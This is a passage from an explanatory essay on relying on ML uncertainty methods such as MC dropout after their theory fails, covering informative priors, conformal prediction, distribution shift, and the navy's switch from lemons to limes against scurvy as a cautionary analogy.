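People often know something about a failure rate before they run any tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that they should include this knowledge in a Bayesian prior, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". It also warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.064 per cent.

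The value of a rationale could be expressed as a number of clean tests. Suppose a developer's theory justified as much confidence as 7,000 of them. Combined with 3,000 real clean tests, it would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. If the theory then failed, the bound would rise to 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, and the developer would need 7,000 more clean tests to make up the difference. In practice, nobody has a reliable way to convert a theorem about dropout into a number of tests.

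### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed over several decades, uses test results to build prediction sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and some labelled examples that played no part in training, called calibration data. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90 per cent, it works as follows:

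1. Choose a score that is higher when an answer fits the model's prediction less well, such as one minus the probability the model gives that answer.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the 99 examples.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new input, put every answer that scores at or below the threshold in the prediction set.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the network gives a new scan probabilities of 0.70 for "healthy", 0.25 for "benign" and 0.05 for "cancer". The scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95, so the set contains "healthy" and "benign".

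The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100 (highest). The correct answer is in the set if that rank is 90 or lower, so the probability is 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability. In general, for n examples and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

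This argument uses no prior or posterior. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) says the technique works "without any assumptions at all on the model", so it can give MC dropout's spread a new justification. For a numerical prediction, the score can be the size of the error divided by the spread. If the 90th smallest score is 2.5, and a new input has an average prediction of 40 and a spread of 2, the band is 40 ± 2.5 × 2, or 35 to 45. A developer who took the spread to be the standard deviation of a bell curve would have multiplied it by about 1.64 instead, making the band too narrow.

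If the spread were unrelated to the size of the errors, the bands would still contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time, but they would be too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. So the guarantee replaces the Bayesian rationale with a weaker claim about how often the bands are right on average. It doesn't establish that the spread measures what the network hasn't learned.

The weaker claim may not be the one the hospital needs. Suppose the hospital accepts the network's answer when the set contains a single diagnosis and refers every other scan to a doctor. If a fifth of the sets list every possible diagnosis and the rest list only one, the full sets are always right, so the guarantee would hold even if the single diagnoses were right only 87.5 per cent of the time. Patients would also like a guarantee for scans like their own. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction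 and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) cites proofs that this is impossible for arbitrary continuous data, so such a guarantee requires further assumptions.

The 90 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With a set of only 99 examples, the true rate typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 points. Very high targets need more data, as they do under the rule of three, and a useful threshold for 99.9 per cent coverage requires at least 999 calibration examples.

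### When the data change

The rank argument works only if the new example is exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that reordering all the examples, including the new one, wouldn't change their joint probability. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations as "all too common" and warns that the standard procedure can then produce misleading sets.

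Coverage can fall even when the calibration data included every kind of input. Suppose half the calibration scans are easy and half are hard, and the threshold covers 98 per cent of the easy ones and 82 per cent of the hard ones, averaging 90 per cent. If 90 per cent of the hospital's new scans are hard, coverage drops to 83.6 per cent. If 90 per cent are easy, it rises to 96.4 per cent, and the prediction sets are larger than necessary. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains both effects and offers a method that adapts when the new mix is unknown.

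An older remedy is to weight the calibration data. If children supplied 10 per cent of the calibration scans but will supply half of the new ones, each child's scan counts five times and each adult's scan counts about 0.56 times. The developer has to know or estimate these weights, and weighting can't help if the calibration data contain no children.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) lists several other approaches. Some assume label shift, in which the proportions of different diseases change but each disease still looks the same on a scan. Others use robust optimisation to protect against a range of possible shifts, and still others are designed for data that arrive over time. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* uses unlabelled data from the new setting, which is practical for a hospital because a new scanner produces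 images long before anyone confirms the diagnoses. In June 2026, *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* added another method for shifts of unknown form.

These methods still need an assumption, though a weaker one than the original. The hospital has to argue that its new scans differ from the old ones only in the way its method allows. That argument is also a rationale, but it is about scans and patients, which the hospital can examine, rather than a network's posterior.

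### Lemons and limes

A mistaken rationale can cause harm even when the treatment works, as happened with scurvy. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy, two men to each. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered quickly, and one was fit for duty within six days. The trial also included evidence that acid was not the cure. Lind saw no remarkable change in the two men who took vinegar. Two others took elixir of vitriol, which contains sulphuric acid, and Lind noted that a marine had developed scurvy after three weeks on it.

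*Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (Chick, 1953) reports that the navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795. Its hospital at Haslar had admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780, but admitted only two from 1806 to 1810. Nobody knew about vitamin C, and some doctors thought the acid in the juice was responsible. *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* (Trotter, 1800) reported that crystals of citric acid cured scurvy as well as the freshest fruit did. Citric acid doesn't cure scurvy, so these recoveries must have had another cause, but Trotter had no untreated patients for comparison.

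Around 1860, the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. According to the blog Idle Words (2010), the motives were mainly colonial, since the limes came from British plantations, but the belief that acidity worked against scurvy made the more acidic limes seem even better than lemons. *Forgotten Knowledge*, in the student magazine BlueSci, gives a similar account. Chick doesn't mention acidity but blames the name "lime juice", which people used for both fruits. The two explanations are compatible, but the evidence that the belief about acidity influenced the decision is weaker than the evidence for the switch and its results.

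Steamships had made voyages shorter, so for years few sailors went without fresh food long enough to need the juice. In 1875, an Arctic expedition under George Nares suffered badly from scurvy despite its lime juice. An inquiry blamed Nares for leaving the juice out of the sledging rations, although diaries show that the sledge parties took some, according to the polar history site Freeze Frame. An expedition that left in 1850 with lemon juice had stayed almost free of scurvy for two years.

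Animal experiments finally explained the difference. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reports that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was useless. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a daily ration of lime juice and recovered on the same amount of lemon juice. By then, the failure of limes had made doctors doubt the original cure. Some blamed tainted meat, and Robert Scott's Antarctic expeditions chose their provisions based on that theory.

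The wrong theory did little harm while the navy kept serving lemon juice. It became dangerous when people could use it to judge a substitute, because they would then look at the wrong property. The same is true of a technique whose rationale has failed. The failed rationale for MC dropout does little harm while a hospital uses the method on the network and the kind of scans it has tested. But if the hospital installs a larger network, changes the dropout rate or buys a new scanner, it has to know which features of the old arrangement made the method work, or test again.

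### When continued use is defensible

A developer who keeps using a technique after its rationale has failed should claim only what the tests measured, for inputs like those in the tests. Relying on those results still requires a rationale, because future inputs can't be tested yet and the developer has to assume they will be similar. But that assumption is usually easier to check than the failed rationale. A hospital, for example, knows which scanners it owns and which patients it treats.

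The more harm a failure could cause, the more independent tests are needed. Three thousand clean tests may be enough if a failure only delays a routine report. For a catastrophe, a risk of one in a million per use may be too high, and few developers could run three million realistic tests. Testing alone can't show that such a risk is low enough, so the developer also needs a sound rationale, a separate safeguard or a limit on what the system can do.

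Every change of model, scale or setting calls for new tests, which is expensive because models change often and someone has to label the test data. Developers will be tempted to treat some changes as too small to matter, but they need a theory to judge which changes matter. The navy may have seen replacing one "lime juice" with another as a small change. A short retest would help somewhat, because as few as 300 tests without a failure would rule out a failure rate much above 1 per cent.

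Someone also has to keep checking results in use, including a random sample of the cases that the method passed as safe. Monitoring finds failures only after they happen, and it works best when failures are frequent, visible and reversible. The navy's lime juice went 15 years without a demanding trial, and then men fell ill in the Arctic, far from any other remedy.

The technique should do better than simple alternatives at the same cost, such as sending randomly chosen scans to a doctor. But such comparisons favour methods that work on familiar inputs, so a method with a slightly worse score but a sound rationale could be the better choice if the inputs are likely to change.

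Lastly, the safety argument should stop citing the failed rationale. A partly correct theory still contains information, so the developer can cite only the part that survives, along with the claim it supports. For MC dropout, the surviving theory supports the claim that training minimises a well-defined quantity, but not the claim that predictions will spread out on unfamiliar scans.
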